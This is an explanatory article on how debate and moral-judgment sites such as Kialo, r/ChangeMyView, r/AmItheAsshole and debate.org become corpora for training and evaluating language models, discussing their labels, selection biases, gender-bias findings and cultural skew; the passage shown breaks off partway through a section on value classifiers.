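# Crowdsourced debate platforms as training and evaluation data on moral argument

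## What are debate platforms, and how do their debates become data?

A debate platform is a public website where volunteers post arguments or verdicts on a question under set rules. Many of the questions are moral. Users argue over abortion, the death penalty or the torture of prisoners, and on some sites they ask strangers to judge a quarrel with a sister or a flatmate. Since the mid-2010s, language researchers have copied these sites in bulk and turned them into argument corpora, which are collections of arguments prepared for research, usually with labels such as which side an argument takes or how strong readers found it. They use the corpora to train and test language models.

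Researchers like this material because the users have already done much of the annotation. As they debate, users mark things such as which sentence answers which and who was persuaded, which nobody does in a newspaper column or a family row. But each site has its own rules, and researchers can recover only what those rules led users to record.

### Kialo

Kialo, which the entrepreneur Errikos Pitsos launched in August 2017, has the strictest format. A user opens a debate by writing a thesis, the main claim under debate. Other users add claims, which are statements of under 500 characters, and each claim must support or oppose exactly one claim already on the page. Supporting claims go in a "pro" column and opposing claims in a "con" column, and a claim's column gives its stance. Since every claim can receive pros and cons of its own, the debate grows into an argument tree with the thesis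 at the root.

Kialo's moderators reject remarks that make no self-contained point and correct claims that sit in the wrong column. This is why Boschi, Young and colleagues tested their theory of online discussion on Kialo in *Who has the last word?* (2021). With a site like Twitter, a researcher first has to work out which posts are arguments and whether each reply agrees or disagrees with the post above it.

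Researchers have also used the impact votes and edits that Kialo users make. In an impact vote, a user sees the whole line of argument and rates how much a claim affects the claim above it, on a five-step scale from "no impact" to "very high impact". Users also propose edits to each other's claims, which moderators accept or reject, and the site keeps every version.

Separate teams have built corpora from these different parts of the site. For *GraphNLI*, Agarwal, Joglekar and colleagues (2022) used a snapshot of whole debates that includes each claim's text, place in the tree, stance, votes, author, and posting and editing times. The median debate has 68 arguments and the mean is 204, so a few very large debates account for much of the text. In the vast majority of debates, 40% to 60% of the replies are supportive. For *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument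 Impact*, Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2019) collected claims with their impact votes. For *Learning From Revisions*, Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021) collected the edit histories.

### Two Reddit communities

r/ChangeMyView sets one person against everybody else. Kal Turnbull, a Scottish musician who was 17 at the time, started this section of the discussion site Reddit in January 2013. A user posts an opinion, gives the reasons for it in at least 500 characters, and undertakes to answer challengers promptly. Anyone may try to change the poster's mind. When a reply succeeds, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and an explanation of how and why the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a public tally of who has earned the most.

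The standard corpus comes from Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*. Other readers can award deltas too, but the team counted only those from the original poster, whose view was at stake. They then paired similar replies to the same post, one that had earned a delta and one that had not. In one case, the poster argued that drivers should choose their own speed as long as they are not reckless. Two challengers raised much the same practical problems, but only one changed the poster's mind. Such pairs hold the topic and the reader constant, so any difference in outcome is more likely to come from the wording, although Tan and colleagues made no causal claims.

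A delta doesn't show how much a poster's view changed. *Change My View?*, a 2026 paper that uses the same corpus, distinguishes between posters who abandon their view, those who qualify it, and those who merely concede a good point. The paper also notes that the data file records success as 1 and failure as 0, which hides those differences and probably misses smaller shifts in belief.

r/AmItheAsshole is a forum for verdicts more than for debate. It belongs here because research on moral judgment relies on it so heavily. A user describes a conflict from their own life and asks who was at fault. Commenters answer with a tag: YTA ("you're the asshole"), NTA ("not the asshole"), ESH ("everyone sucks here"), NAH ("no assholes here"), or INFO if they need to know more. Most add a sentence or a paragraph of reasons, but nobody has to respond to anybody else's. Readers vote the comments up or down,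 and after 18 hours a bot takes the post's final verdict from the top comment. The community dates from 2013 and had 24.5 million members in August 2026.

Researchers need not adopt the bot's verdict. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, counted the tags across the comments instead. The two methods can produce different labels. Suppose 60 of 100 commenters blame the poster, but the top comment is a witty defence. The bot will label the story "not the asshole", while a researcher who goes by the majority of tags will give it the opposite label. Two datasets could therefore hold the same story with contradictory labels without either containing a mistake.

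### debate.org

On the former debate.org, which opened in 2007, one user argued for a proposition and another against it over one to five rounds, each taking one turn per round. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) describes how other users then voted. They recorded their own stance on the proposition before and after reading the debate, and chose the better debater, or a tie, on four criteria: conduct (1 point), spelling and grammar (1 point), reliability of sources (2 points) and how convincing the arguments were (3 points).

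A debater who made the less convincing arguments but won every other category would still take that voter's ballot by 4 points to 3. So the "winner" in debate.org data can be someone whom voters found less persuasive. Researchers can avoid this by comparing voters' stances before and after the debate and calling the winner whoever converted more voters. Durmus and Cardie used both definitions, one for each of their prediction tasks.

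The site offered more information about its users than any other large debate site. A profile could list age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, religion and politics, along with stances on 48 "big issues" such as abortion and the death penalty. Users supplied these details voluntarily, and *Argument from Old Man's View* (2020), a study of social bias in arguments, warns that they are incomplete and not fully reliable.

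In *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) released the full corpus, which covers ten years of debate.org. It averages about two and a half votes per debate, so few that almost everyone who uses the corpus discards most of it, and the results of the three studies described here rest on rather different subsets. Durmus and Cardie kept 1,635 debates for their own experiment after dropping forfeits and short exchanges. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, needed voters who had judged many debates, and ended with 6,320 debates and 1,131 voters. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) keeps only debates on politics and economics, which leaves 5,376.

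### Arguments written to order

Researchers can also pay people to write arguments instead of collecting them from platforms. The best-known corpus of this sort is IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes how IBM made it. The team chose 71 controversial topics, such as "We should abolish capital punishment", and recruited crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Each contributor saw one topic at a time and wrote one argument for it and one against, in their own words and in 35 to 210 characters. Good arguments earned a bonus. Expert annotators who work with the team wrote 8.6% of the arguments. Altogether, 280 people wrote 30,497 arguments, an average of about 109 each.

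Ten other crowdworkers then read each argument and answered yes or no to one question: would they recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech on the topic, whatever their own opinion? To turn ten answers into a score between 0 and 1, the team weighted each worker by reliability, meaning how well that worker's answers had matched those of others who judged the same items:

score = (summed reliability of workers who answered yes) ÷ (summed reliability of all workers who answered)

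If three workers have reliabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the most reliable one says yes, the score is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, compared with 0.33 for a plain count. The team also tried a statistical model called MACE, which estimates the "true" yes or no behind the answers and so pushes most arguments close to 0 or 1. The same ten answers can therefore produce a middling label or an extreme one, depending on the formula. The argument that racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor scored 1, the top of the scale. An ungrammatical line about subsidising student loans scored 0.05.

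This procedure gives the researcher much more control than a platform does. Every argument has ten raters who answered the same question under the same instructions, whereas in the Kialo impact-vote corpus more than half of the claims have fewer than three votes and a few have hundreds. But each contributor was paid to argue both sides, so the text doesn't show what that person believes or whether they cared about the issue. Contributors also didn't reply to one another, so the IBM corpus has no tree of objections and answers.

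### How big the corpora are

| Corpus | Contents | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kialo, whole debates | 1,560 debates | up to 28 January 2020 | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Kialo, impact votes | 47,219 claims on 741 topics, 241,884 votes | published 2019 | Durmus and colleagues |
| Kialo, revisions | 1,628 debates, 124,312 claims, 210,222 before-and-after pairs | up to 26 June 2020 | Skitalinskaya and colleagues |
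| r/ChangeMyView | 20,626 discussions, about 1.26 million posts and replies | January 2013 to August 2015 | Tan and colleagues |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 33,421 stories whose authors gave age and gender | published 2024 | Betti and colleagues |
| debate.org | 78,376 debates, 199,210 votes, 45,348 users | October 2007 to November 2017 | Durmus and Cardie |
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | 30,497 arguments on 71 topics | published 2019 | Gretz and colleagues |

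Totals like these should be read with some caution. A mean of 204 arguments across 1,560 Kialo debates implies about 318,000 arguments, yet the revision corpus, drawn from slightly more debates five months later, has 124,312 unique claims. Different cleaning rules probably explain part of the gap. For example, Skitalinskaya and colleagues dropped non-English debates. Kialo has also grown a good deal since then. By July 2023 its operators counted over 18,000 public debates and 720,000 claims.

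The age of these collections matters more than their size, because researchers keep reusing the old ones. Assembling a new collection is a lot of work, and a familiar one allows comparison with earlier results. A language model may well be tested in late 2026 on an argument that a debate.org user wrote in 2008. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of how storytelling persuades, draws its threads from the 2013–2015 r/ChangeMyView corpus.

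### One branch, three records

Durmus and colleagues print part of the tree from a Kialo debate on the thesis "Physical torture of prisoners is an acceptable interrogation tool". One user opposes the thesis with the claim "It is morally wrong to harm a defenseless person". Below it, another user supports that objection with the claim "It is illegitimate for state actors to harm someone without the process".

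The simplest record consists of a parent claim, a child claim and a stance. This branch gives two such records: the claim about defenceless people is paired with the thesis and labelled "oppose", and the claim about state actors is paired with the claim about defenceless people and labelled "support". From thousands of these pairs, a model can learn to tell whether one statement supports or opposes another. *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) takes 13,060 supporting and 12,459 opposing examples from this same corpus, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right only about half the time.

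Stance labels are easy to misread because they always refer to the parent. The claim about state actors is labelled "support", but it supports an objection to torture. To find its stance on the thesis, a researcher has to multiply the signs along the path, with +1 for support and −1 for opposition. Here (+1) × (−1) = −1, which means against torture. This rule is only a rough guide, because a user who opposes a bad argument against torture gets (−1) × (−1) = +1 and would be counted as supporting torture, when they may only object to the quality of the argument.

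The next kind of record keeps the path from the thesis down to a claim and attaches an impact label to that claim. For the claim about state actors, the path has three steps and the label is "not impactful", because most voters chose "no impact" or "low impact". The objection above it got most of its votes at "very high impact". Durmus and colleagues merged the five grades into three and kept only claims with at least five votes and more than 60% agreement, which left 7,386 of the original 47,219. They store the path because the label makes little sense without it. The same sentence sometimes appears in two places on Kialo and gets a different label in each, which would make sense if voters rate how well a point serves the argument at that step.

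The remaining kind of record pairs a claim with a later version of it. In the claim about state actors, for example, the author seems to have meant "without due process". If a user proposed that correction and a moderator accepted it, the file would gain a pair with the old wording, the new wording and the type of change. The pair also carries an implied label, because Skitalinskaya and colleagues assume that the later version is better.

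That assumption mostly held in a manual check. Two of the researchers read 315 random pairs and judged that the edit had improved the claim in 292 (93%) and made it worse in six. The researchers also used the assumption to derive more pairs. A claim with four versions has three pairs of consecutive versions, but if each version is better than the one before it, then version four is also better than versions one and two, and version three is better than version one. That makes six pairs. Across the corpus, this raises the total from 210,222 pairs to 377,659.

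"Better" has a deliberately narrow meaning here. Comparing versions of the same claim holds the topic and stance constant, so the versions differ mostly in phrasing. Of the edits labeled with a type, 92% are clarifications, spelling and grammar corrections, or changes to links. One clarification changed dogs that help disabled people "function better" to dogs that help them "navigate the world better". Moderators enter the type in a free text field, and some of their labels are odd. A change from "African American soldiers" to "Black soldiers" is labeled as a typo and grammar correction, though many people would consider it more than that. A model trained on the revision corpus would learn how to tidy a claim about torture but almost nothing about whether the claim is true.

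### Reasons, verdicts and signs of persuasion

The sites and corpora above provide three kinds of data, and much confusion in this field comes from treating one kind as another.

Reasons are the texts that people offer for or against something, such as claims on Kialo, rounds on debate.org, replies on r/ChangeMyView, and the paid arguments in the IBM corpus. A dataset can include reasons that nobody believes. Verdicts are judgments about who or what is right or wrong. The main source is the tags on r/AmItheAsshole, but the stances that debate.org users took on the 48 big issues also count. A verdict can come without a reason, since a commenter may type only "NTA". Signs of persuasion are traces of an argument's effect on a reader, such as a delta or a debate.org voter's change of stance. Impact votes fit loosely here, because a Kialo user can rate a claim as weighty without changing their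 mind. These signs may not track the quality of an argument.

Researchers often add their own labels to the arguments. A value label names the value that an argument appeals to, such as security or fairness. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers check each of 9,324 arguments against a list of 54 values. One argument defends economic sanctions because they provide security and ensure fair treatment, and its labels fall under societal security and universal concern for others. The team took 7,368 of the arguments from the IBM corpus, using only those that at least half of IBM's raters had approved. A good deal of later work on values therefore uses arguments by the paid writers of 2019, on the 71 topics IBM chose.

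### From records to models

A language model meets this material at different stages, and the stage makes a difference to what it can pick up.

In pretraining, developers have a model predict hidden words, or the next word, in vast amounts of text. After each prediction, they slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. Betti and colleagues point out that Reddit makes up a considerable part of such text. At this stage, a quarrel on r/AmItheAsshole is ordinary text with no separate label for the verdict, and the model learns its phrasing and attitudes together.

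Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset. In a typical case, Durmus and colleagues started from BERT, which Google researchers had already pretrained, and added a small final layer that classifies each claim as impactful, medium impact or not impactful. They then trained the model on 70% of their 7,386 claims, for at most ten passes through the data. One version received only the claim as input, while others also received its parent or more of the path above it.

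Evaluation means measuring a model on examples that it did not train on. Durmus and colleagues set aside 15% of the claims to decide when to stop training, and another 15% for the final test. About 58% of their claims are labeled "impactful", so a model's score should be compared with the 58% that a program would get by always answering "impactful". Test material can also leak into training through similar arguments. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept all arguments with the same conclusion in the same set, because training on fifty arguments about sanctions would make the fifty-first easier. Debates can also be used to evaluate a model without fine-tuning it. The 2026 study of political debates replays old debate.org exchanges to a chatbot as if the debater were talking to it.

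A reward model is a model that scores outputs, and developers use its scores to train or steer another model. To build one they usually collect pairs of texts in which people preferred one to the other, and train the model to give the preferred text the higher score. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer text A to text B at

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

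If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and if A leads by one point, it is about 73%. Skitalinskaya and colleagues used a model from this family to rank the versions of a claim. Debate data suits these models because it already contains pairs, such as a revised claim and its original, or a reply that won a delta and one that did not. A reward model trained on revisions would favour tidy claims, while one trained on deltas would favour whatever persuades posters on r/ChangeMyView.

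### What people judge and what is right

Counting votes can establish the descriptive statement that most voters on Kialo gave very high impact to the claim that harming a defenceless person is wrong. Establishing the normative statement that such harm is wrong requires a further premise, such as that wide agreement among thoughtful people is evidence of what is right. That is a respectable position in moral philosophy, but the dataset does not supply it, and it needs its own defence. An impact vote on Kialo is also not a vote on whether the claim is true. A user who thinks torture is sometimes permissible can still rate "harming a defenceless person is wrong" as the most serious objection to it.

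The technical term "justified" can hide the difference between the state of a discussion and whether a claim is right. Boschi and colleagues call an argument "justified" if nobody has attacked it, or if every argument that attacks it is itself unjustified. If a debate contained only the torture thesis and the objection about defenceless people, the objection would be justified, because nobody had attacked it, and the thesis would not be. If one user then posted an attack on the objection and nobody replied, the new claim would be justified, the objection would not be, and "Physical torture of prisoners is an acceptable interrogation tool" would become justified again. The definition works well for describing the state of a discussion, which is how Boschi and colleagues use it, but it has no bearing on whether torture is acceptable.

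Verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole are even easier to mistake for facts about who was in the wrong, because each commenter really is making a moral judgment. Betti and colleagues treat the collected verdicts as data about the commenters. They found that the odds of a negative verdict were 2.21 times as high for male authors as for female ones. When they compared men and women who told similar stories, the ratio fell to 1.52, and among the pairs that human raters confirmed as similar, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the gap seems to come from the situations that men and women choose to post about. The researchers could learn this about how the community judges without deciding whether any poster had in fact behaved badly.

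A model that predicts these verdicts accurately has likewise learned something descriptive. But a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot to give the same verdicts as advice is treating the commenters' judgment as the standard for what the chatbot should tell people, even though the file and labels have not changed. A high accuracy score does not support that choice.

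## Who takes part, and which moral arguments get recorded?

The people who comment on r/AmItheAsshole and the users of the other platforms are not random samples of any population. Selection bias is the error that results when the people or texts in a dataset differ systematically from those outside it. On a debate platform, it can enter at six points: who joins the site, which topics they raise, who decides to speak, which arguments moderators allow, which ones reach readers, and which ones researchers keep. At each point, some kinds of moral argument are more likely than others to drop out.

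### Who joins

The best demographic figures are for Reddit. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, found that 26% of US adults use the site, up from 18% in 2021. About four in ten college graduates use it, compared with 15% of people with a high school education or less. Men, Democrats and adults under 30 are also more likely to use it than others are. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) gives a finer breakdown, but only for people who regularly get news on Reddit.

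These sitewide figures are a poor guide to any one community. The only broad survey of r/AmItheAsshole seems to be one that a journalist ran in August 2019, with the moderators' help, for Vice's *This Is Who Decides If You’re the Asshole*. More than 15,000 people answered. For *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) instead collected the ages and genders that 105,376 users had stated in their posts.

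| | Regular Reddit news users, US, 2025 | r/AmItheAsshole survey, 2019 | r/AmItheAsshole posters, up to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Pew Research Center | Vice | Hou and colleagues |
| Sex | 67% men | 63% women | 69% women |
| Age | 39% aged 18–29, 46% aged 30–49 | 77% aged 18–34 | median birth year 1998 |
| Country | US only | 68% North America, 22% Europe | no figure |
| Education | 41% college graduates | no figure | no figure |
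| Politics | 63% Democrats or leaning Democratic | about 75% left of centre | no figure |

Most respondents to the 2019 survey of r/AmItheAsshole were women, although Reddit's users are mostly men. The survey may overstate women's share, because respondents were volunteers who made up about 1.5% of the community, and women tend to answer surveys more often than men. One moderator also suspected that the angry teenage boys he deals with had not responded. But Hou and colleagues found a large female majority with a different method, so it is probably real, at least among people who post. The figures on politics are less reliable, and the community has grown about twentyfold from its 1.2 million members in 2019.

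No good survey of r/ChangeMyView users seems to exist, so the evidence about them is indirect and comes from their habits. *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2022) found that they comment more than users of r/AskReddit, a general question forum, and take part in more than twice as many communities. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) scored users of four political communities, two on the left and two on the right, by the news outlets they linked to. Those who also took part in r/ChangeMyView were less partisan than the rest. This fits the forum's purpose, but it means that committed partisans probably contribute less than their share.

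There is even less information about Kialo's participants. *AI in the Gray* (Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes about 2,900 Kialo debates in some detail, but does not report the age, sex, country, education or politics of the people who wrote them.

The 2019 survey gives some indication of which moral arguments go missing at this stage. It included a questionnaire from moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on intuitions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents gave the most weight to harm and fairness and the least to purity. Fewer than 15% called themselves Christian, about 1% were Muslim, and 3.4% were 45 or older. So when a 25-year-old describes a row with her mother, very few of the people who judge it are her mother's age, and few are likely to argue from religious duty or respect for parents. National and linguistic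 skew narrows the range of arguments further.

### What they choose to raise

r/AmItheAsshole users bring quarrels with people they know. Hou and colleagues sorted 36,163 posts by the relationship at stake and found that 49% concerned family, 28% romance and 14% friendship. Only 65 posts, or 0.2%, fell under "society". A model that learned morality from these posts would see plenty of weddings and shared flats, and almost nothing about taxes, prisons or what people owe to future generations.

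Posters also choose which of their own quarrels to describe, and the corpus contains their account but not the other person's. The community blamed the poster in only 22% of the stories that Betti and colleagues analysed. Perhaps people mostly post when they expect the community to side with them. Another explanation, which the psychologist Peter Ditto gave in an interview with Vice, is that people excuse their own behaviour by pointing to circumstances, and readers who learn those circumstances tend to excuse it too.

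### Who speaks up

Most users say little or nothing. Just over half of respondents to the 2019 survey had never posted or commented on r/AmItheAsshole, and 3.6% commented frequently. There seems to be no good figure for the share of verdicts that the busiest users write, but it must be large. Hou and colleagues found that users who both post and comment averaged under 30 comments each, with a standard deviation above 160, so a few accounts must write a great many. They excluded users with more than 100 comments to keep them from dominating the results.

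Unequal posting matters most when it goes along with a particular opinion. The share of posts that express view A is

observed share of A = (population share of A × posting rate of A) ÷ (sum of population share × posting rate over all views)

Suppose 30% of people hold view A and 3% of them post, while 70% hold view B and 1% of them post. Then A contributes 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.009 and B contributes 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. A's share of the posts is 0.009 ÷ 0.016, or 56%, so it looks like the majority opinion even though most people hold view B.

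Posting rates seem to depend on opinion. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) tested an old theory that people keep quiet when they believe most of the group disagrees with them, which makes their view look even rarer and silences more people. They asked members of political communities on Reddit how likely they were to share their opinions on topics such as abortion and affirmative action, and counted only opinions the member thought the community should allow. Members said they would probably speak in 47.2% of answers when they believed the majority agreed with them, and in 27.9% when they believed they were in the minority. At those rates, a 70% majority would write about 80% of the posts, according to the formula.

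The study rests on 439 answers from 58 people predicting their own behaviour, but Zhao and colleagues also have some evidence from actual posts. On r/politics, where every post must link to a news article, 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal but 74.4% of the links were liberal. By the formula, liberals would have to post about twice as often per head as everyone else to produce that gap. The true difference in posting rates may be smaller, because the kind of ratings researchers use score most big American news outlets as left-leaning, so a conservative who links to one adds to the liberal count.

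The missing arguments are those of people who feel outnumbered, including moderates in a partisan crowd. Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole may also be somewhat more traditional than its silent readers, since survey respondents who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say that they enjoyed passing judgment in public. That finding is a correlation with no controls. Researchers can sometimes correct for unequal posting rates by reweighting, but reweighting can't recover arguments that nobody posted.

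### What moderators remove and readers see

Moderators removed 41.5% of the submissions to r/ChangeMyView in 2022 and 2023, the highest rate among the twelve communities that Zhao and colleagues compared, where the median was 31.9%. Given the forum's rules on reasons and replies, the removals probably most affect people who hold a firm conviction and don't want to defend it to strangers. Many ordinary moral beliefs are held this way. Someone who simply finds it disgusting to eat a dog, and has no further reason to give, would have nothing to post.

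Strict moderation may also discourage people from writing anything in the first place. Zhao and colleagues found that members were less willing to voice minority opinions in communities with higher removal rates, and more willing where they saw the membership as diverse. They had expected strict moderation to make members feel safer about voicing such opinions.

Even when posts stay up, people in a large debate read only a sample of the arguments, as Boschi and colleagues point out, and may accept one because they never reached the reply that refuted it. Their votes then go into the data. Ranking by votes adds to the problem, because the members Zhao and colleagues surveyed were also less willing to upvote views they thought unpopular.

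On r/ChangeMyView, the original poster's response matters most. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers 3,690,687 comments on posts about social and political questions. Of these, 38,165 (1%) earned a delta, and another 504,550 got a reply from the poster but no delta. The other 85% got neither. Some of those comments were unconvincing, but some came too late, sat too deep in the thread or addressed another commenter. A researcher who labels every comment without a delta as a failure therefore groups arguments the poster rejected with arguments the poster never read.

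### What researchers filter out

Researchers then discard most of what they download, usually for sensible reasons. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, dropped every r/AmItheAsshole post with fewer than 50 comments so that the verdicts would reflect a real discussion. This removes cases that few people found interesting or disagreed about. Hou and colleagues, in the best study of who judges whom, kept only 126,716 of 36,951,098 comments, about one in 290, because they needed to know each commenter's age and gender. People state these when they post a story of their own, but 1.72 million of the community's 2.44 million users only comment, so the study largely leaves out the people who do most of the judging.

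Simplifying the labels also loses information. All three r/AmItheAsshole studies mentioned here discard INFO, the tag for commenters who need to know more, although withholding judgment is a moral position. They also merge "everyone sucks here" with "you're the asshole", and "no assholes here" with "not the asshole". In Botzer and colleagues' data, 14% of the verdicts were "everyone sucks here" or "no assholes here". After the merger, a commenter who blamed everyone involved gets the same label as one who blamed only the poster.

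### Why Kialo debates look balanced

In the vast majority of the roughly 2,900 Kialo debates that Ghafouri and colleagues collected, between 40% and 60% of the claims were supporting. An earlier, smaller snapshot of Kialo had shown the same pattern. Kialo's format would tend to produce this balance whatever people believed, so it is not evidence that Kialo's users, or people in general, are evenly split on these questions.

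Kialo's moderators check that each new claim makes a point that the debate does not already contain, so the site records the range of arguments but not how many people support each one. Suppose 900 users reject the thesis that torture is an acceptable interrogation tool and 100 accept it, and each side can think of six distinct arguments. The page will show six pros and six cons. An argument that 900 people find decisive appears once, and so does one that a single user thought up to fill an empty column.

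Each label refers only to the claim directly above, so the percentage of supporting claims doesn't measure support for the thesis. For example, a debate could consist of five objections to torture, each with one supporting claim below it. Half of the ten claims would be labeled "supporting", although all ten are against torture.

This is useful for anyone who wants a list of the main considerations on both sides. But it makes Kialo a poor measure of public opinion, so Ghafouri and colleagues go too far when they present a comparison between chatbots and Kialo debates as showing how much AI has drifted from what the public thinks.

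### Does Reddit judge men more harshly?

Researchers disagree about whether Reddit users are biased against men who ask for judgment, and much of the disagreement comes down to selection.

Botzer and colleagues trained a classifier on r/AmItheAsshole comments to detect whether a commenter blames the poster, which it did with 89% accuracy. They then ran it on the top comment of about 666,000 posts from two other forums, r/relationships and r/relationship_advice, where posters must state their age and gender. Top commenters blamed 35% of the men and 27% of the women on r/relationships, and 33% and 27% on r/relationship_advice. The researchers called the association between gender and blame small, and they could not check the classifier's accuracy outside r/AmItheAsshole.

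The raw gap on r/AmItheAsshole itself is larger. The totals and odds ratio that Betti and colleagues report imply that the community blamed about 31% of male posters and 17% of female posters.

A gap like that can arise even if commenters are unbiased. For example, users might post two kinds of story, one in which the poster broke a promise and one in which somebody broke a promise to the poster. Commenters blame the poster 50% of the time in the first kind and 10% of the time in the second, regardless of the poster's gender. If men post 50 stories of each kind, they receive 25 + 5 = 30 negative verdicts per hundred stories. If women post 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second, they receive 10 + 8 = 18. The totals look like prejudice against men, but the difference comes entirely from the mix of stories each group posts.

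Betti and colleagues compared similar stories to test this explanation. They trained a model to predict from a story's text whether a man had written it. They deleted the tags that gave the writer's age and gender, and randomly swapped words such as "wife" and "husband" so that the model could not rely on them. Then they paired a man's story with a woman's if the model rated both about equally likely to be by a man, the texts were close in meaning and topic, and the writers' ages differed by at most five years.

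In the 699 matched pairs of stories, the community blamed the men more often by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 10). Raters checked 100 of the pairs, and the gap was 3 points where the stories were alike and 30 points where they were not. The researchers concluded that bad matches caused the remaining 6-point gap and that the judges were not biased.

The first half of the argument is convincing, since even imperfect matching cut the gap from about 14 points to 6. The claim of no bias at all is harder to support. For the pairs that were truly alike, the interval runs from −10 to +16 points, wide enough to include the entire raw gap. The pairs also cover only 6% of the men's stories, because most had no close counterpart by a woman. Betti and colleagues also found a small bias against men on one topic, friendship and relationships. The 2021 analysis drew on relationship forums,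 so the two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest.

To explain why men post less flattering stories, Betti and colleagues suggest that men may be more willing to take the risk, or too confident that others will side with them, while women more often come for support. Their raters judged that the men who posted had played a larger part in causing the events they described, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

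Hou and colleagues later found that commenters were 3.18 points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, holding the topic and several other features of the post constant. The effect was 5.4 points when the poster's opponent was of the other gender and vanished when poster and opponent were of the same gender, which suggests that commenters were siding with their own gender. Women wrote 81% of the comments in this data, so female posters shared a gender with 82% of their judges, and male posters with only 20%. Multiplying that difference by 3.18 points gives a disadvantage for men of about 2 points. This rough calculation suggests a real bias that is far too small to explain the raw gap and could easily go undetected in 699 pairs.

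All of these results leave out posters who don't state their gender. Betti and colleagues could identify age and gender in only 15.6% of submissions, and according to *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$s!!* (2021), posters of unknown gender receive more "you're the asshole" verdicts than men or women. The true gap between men and women could be wider than measured if men who expect blame tend not to state their gender, or narrower if women who expect blame do the same.

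## Whose culture do the arguments and labels reflect?

Nine in ten respondents to the 2019 survey of r/AmItheAsshole lived in North America or Europe. A researcher who wants a less Western corpus has to address three skews: which questions people debate, who writes the arguments, and who labels them. All three favour the West in most corpora, so they are easy to mistake for one problem, but correcting one doesn't correct the others. A team can add questions from India but have only Americans label the answers, or recruit labellers in India but give them dilemmas from an American advice column, and researchers have done something close to each.

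### Adding arguments from elsewhere

The corpora with value labels are the clearest case, because their builders were trying to cover more cultures. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) presented Webis-ArgValues-22, a dataset of 5,270 arguments and the forerunner of Touché23-ValueEval. The team took 5,020 of the arguments (95%) from the IBM corpus, which they count as American, and collected 100 from China, 100 from India and 50 from Africa.

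The other samples are narrow as well as small. All the African arguments come from recent editorials on one pan-African news site. The Chinese ones come from the question-and-answer site Zhihu and cover 12 conclusions. The Indian ones come from Group Discussion Ideas, a website whose 16 listed authors set out the pros and cons of topics in the Indian news. Kiesel and colleagues picked these sources because students from those places had recommended them as authentic.

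Mirzakhmedova and colleagues then expanded the collection to 9,324 arguments from six sources for Touché23-ValueEval.

| Source | Arguments | Conclusions | Material | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | 7,368 | 71 | paid arguments on set topics | training and testing |
| Conference on the Future of Europe | 1,098 | 431 | comments on an EU consultation website | training and testing |
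| Group Discussion Ideas | 399 | 93 | pros and cons from Indian news | training and testing |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 279 | 81 | Islamic sermons, letters and sayings | testing only |
| Zhihu | 100 | 12 | answers on a Chinese website | validation only |
| The New York Times | 80 | 80 | 12 editorials about the pandemic | testing only |

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues correctly report that the share of arguments from outside the USA rose from 5% to 20%, but more than half of the non-American arguments are European. The new corpus has 778 Indian, Chinese and Islamic arguments, or 8.3% of the total, while Chinese, Indian and African arguments made up 4.7% of the earlier corpus. The 50 African arguments are missing from the new corpus. Very little of the added variety is in the training set, where 226 Indian arguments are the only non-Western ones among 5,393.

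Even the European part of the data is limited to English. Users of the consultation website could write in any of the EU's 24 official languages, but the team was short of time and left out proposals in the other 23, such as Polish.

The main obstacle was labelling arguments, not finding them. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had collected another 1,047 arguments from Islamic sources but ran out of time to label them. Those arguments would have made the Islamic part larger than the European one. Labelling is slow because three people judge each argument against 54 values, which takes 162 yes-or-no answers.

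### How classifiers did on unfamiliar sources

Both teams tested whether a model that had learned to spot values in familiar arguments could do the same elsewhere. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They calculated F1 for each value and averaged the scores, so a rare value counts as much as a common one. As a baseline, they used a program that assigns every value to every argument, which gives it perfect recall but very low precision.

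Kiesel and colleagues trained BERT on American arguments only. On the 54 individual values, it scored 0.25 on unseen American arguments, 0.30 on Indian ones, 0.21 on Chinese ones and 0.20 on African ones. It scored highest on the Indian arguments, perhaps because their source website's authors edit their points into clear, short statements.

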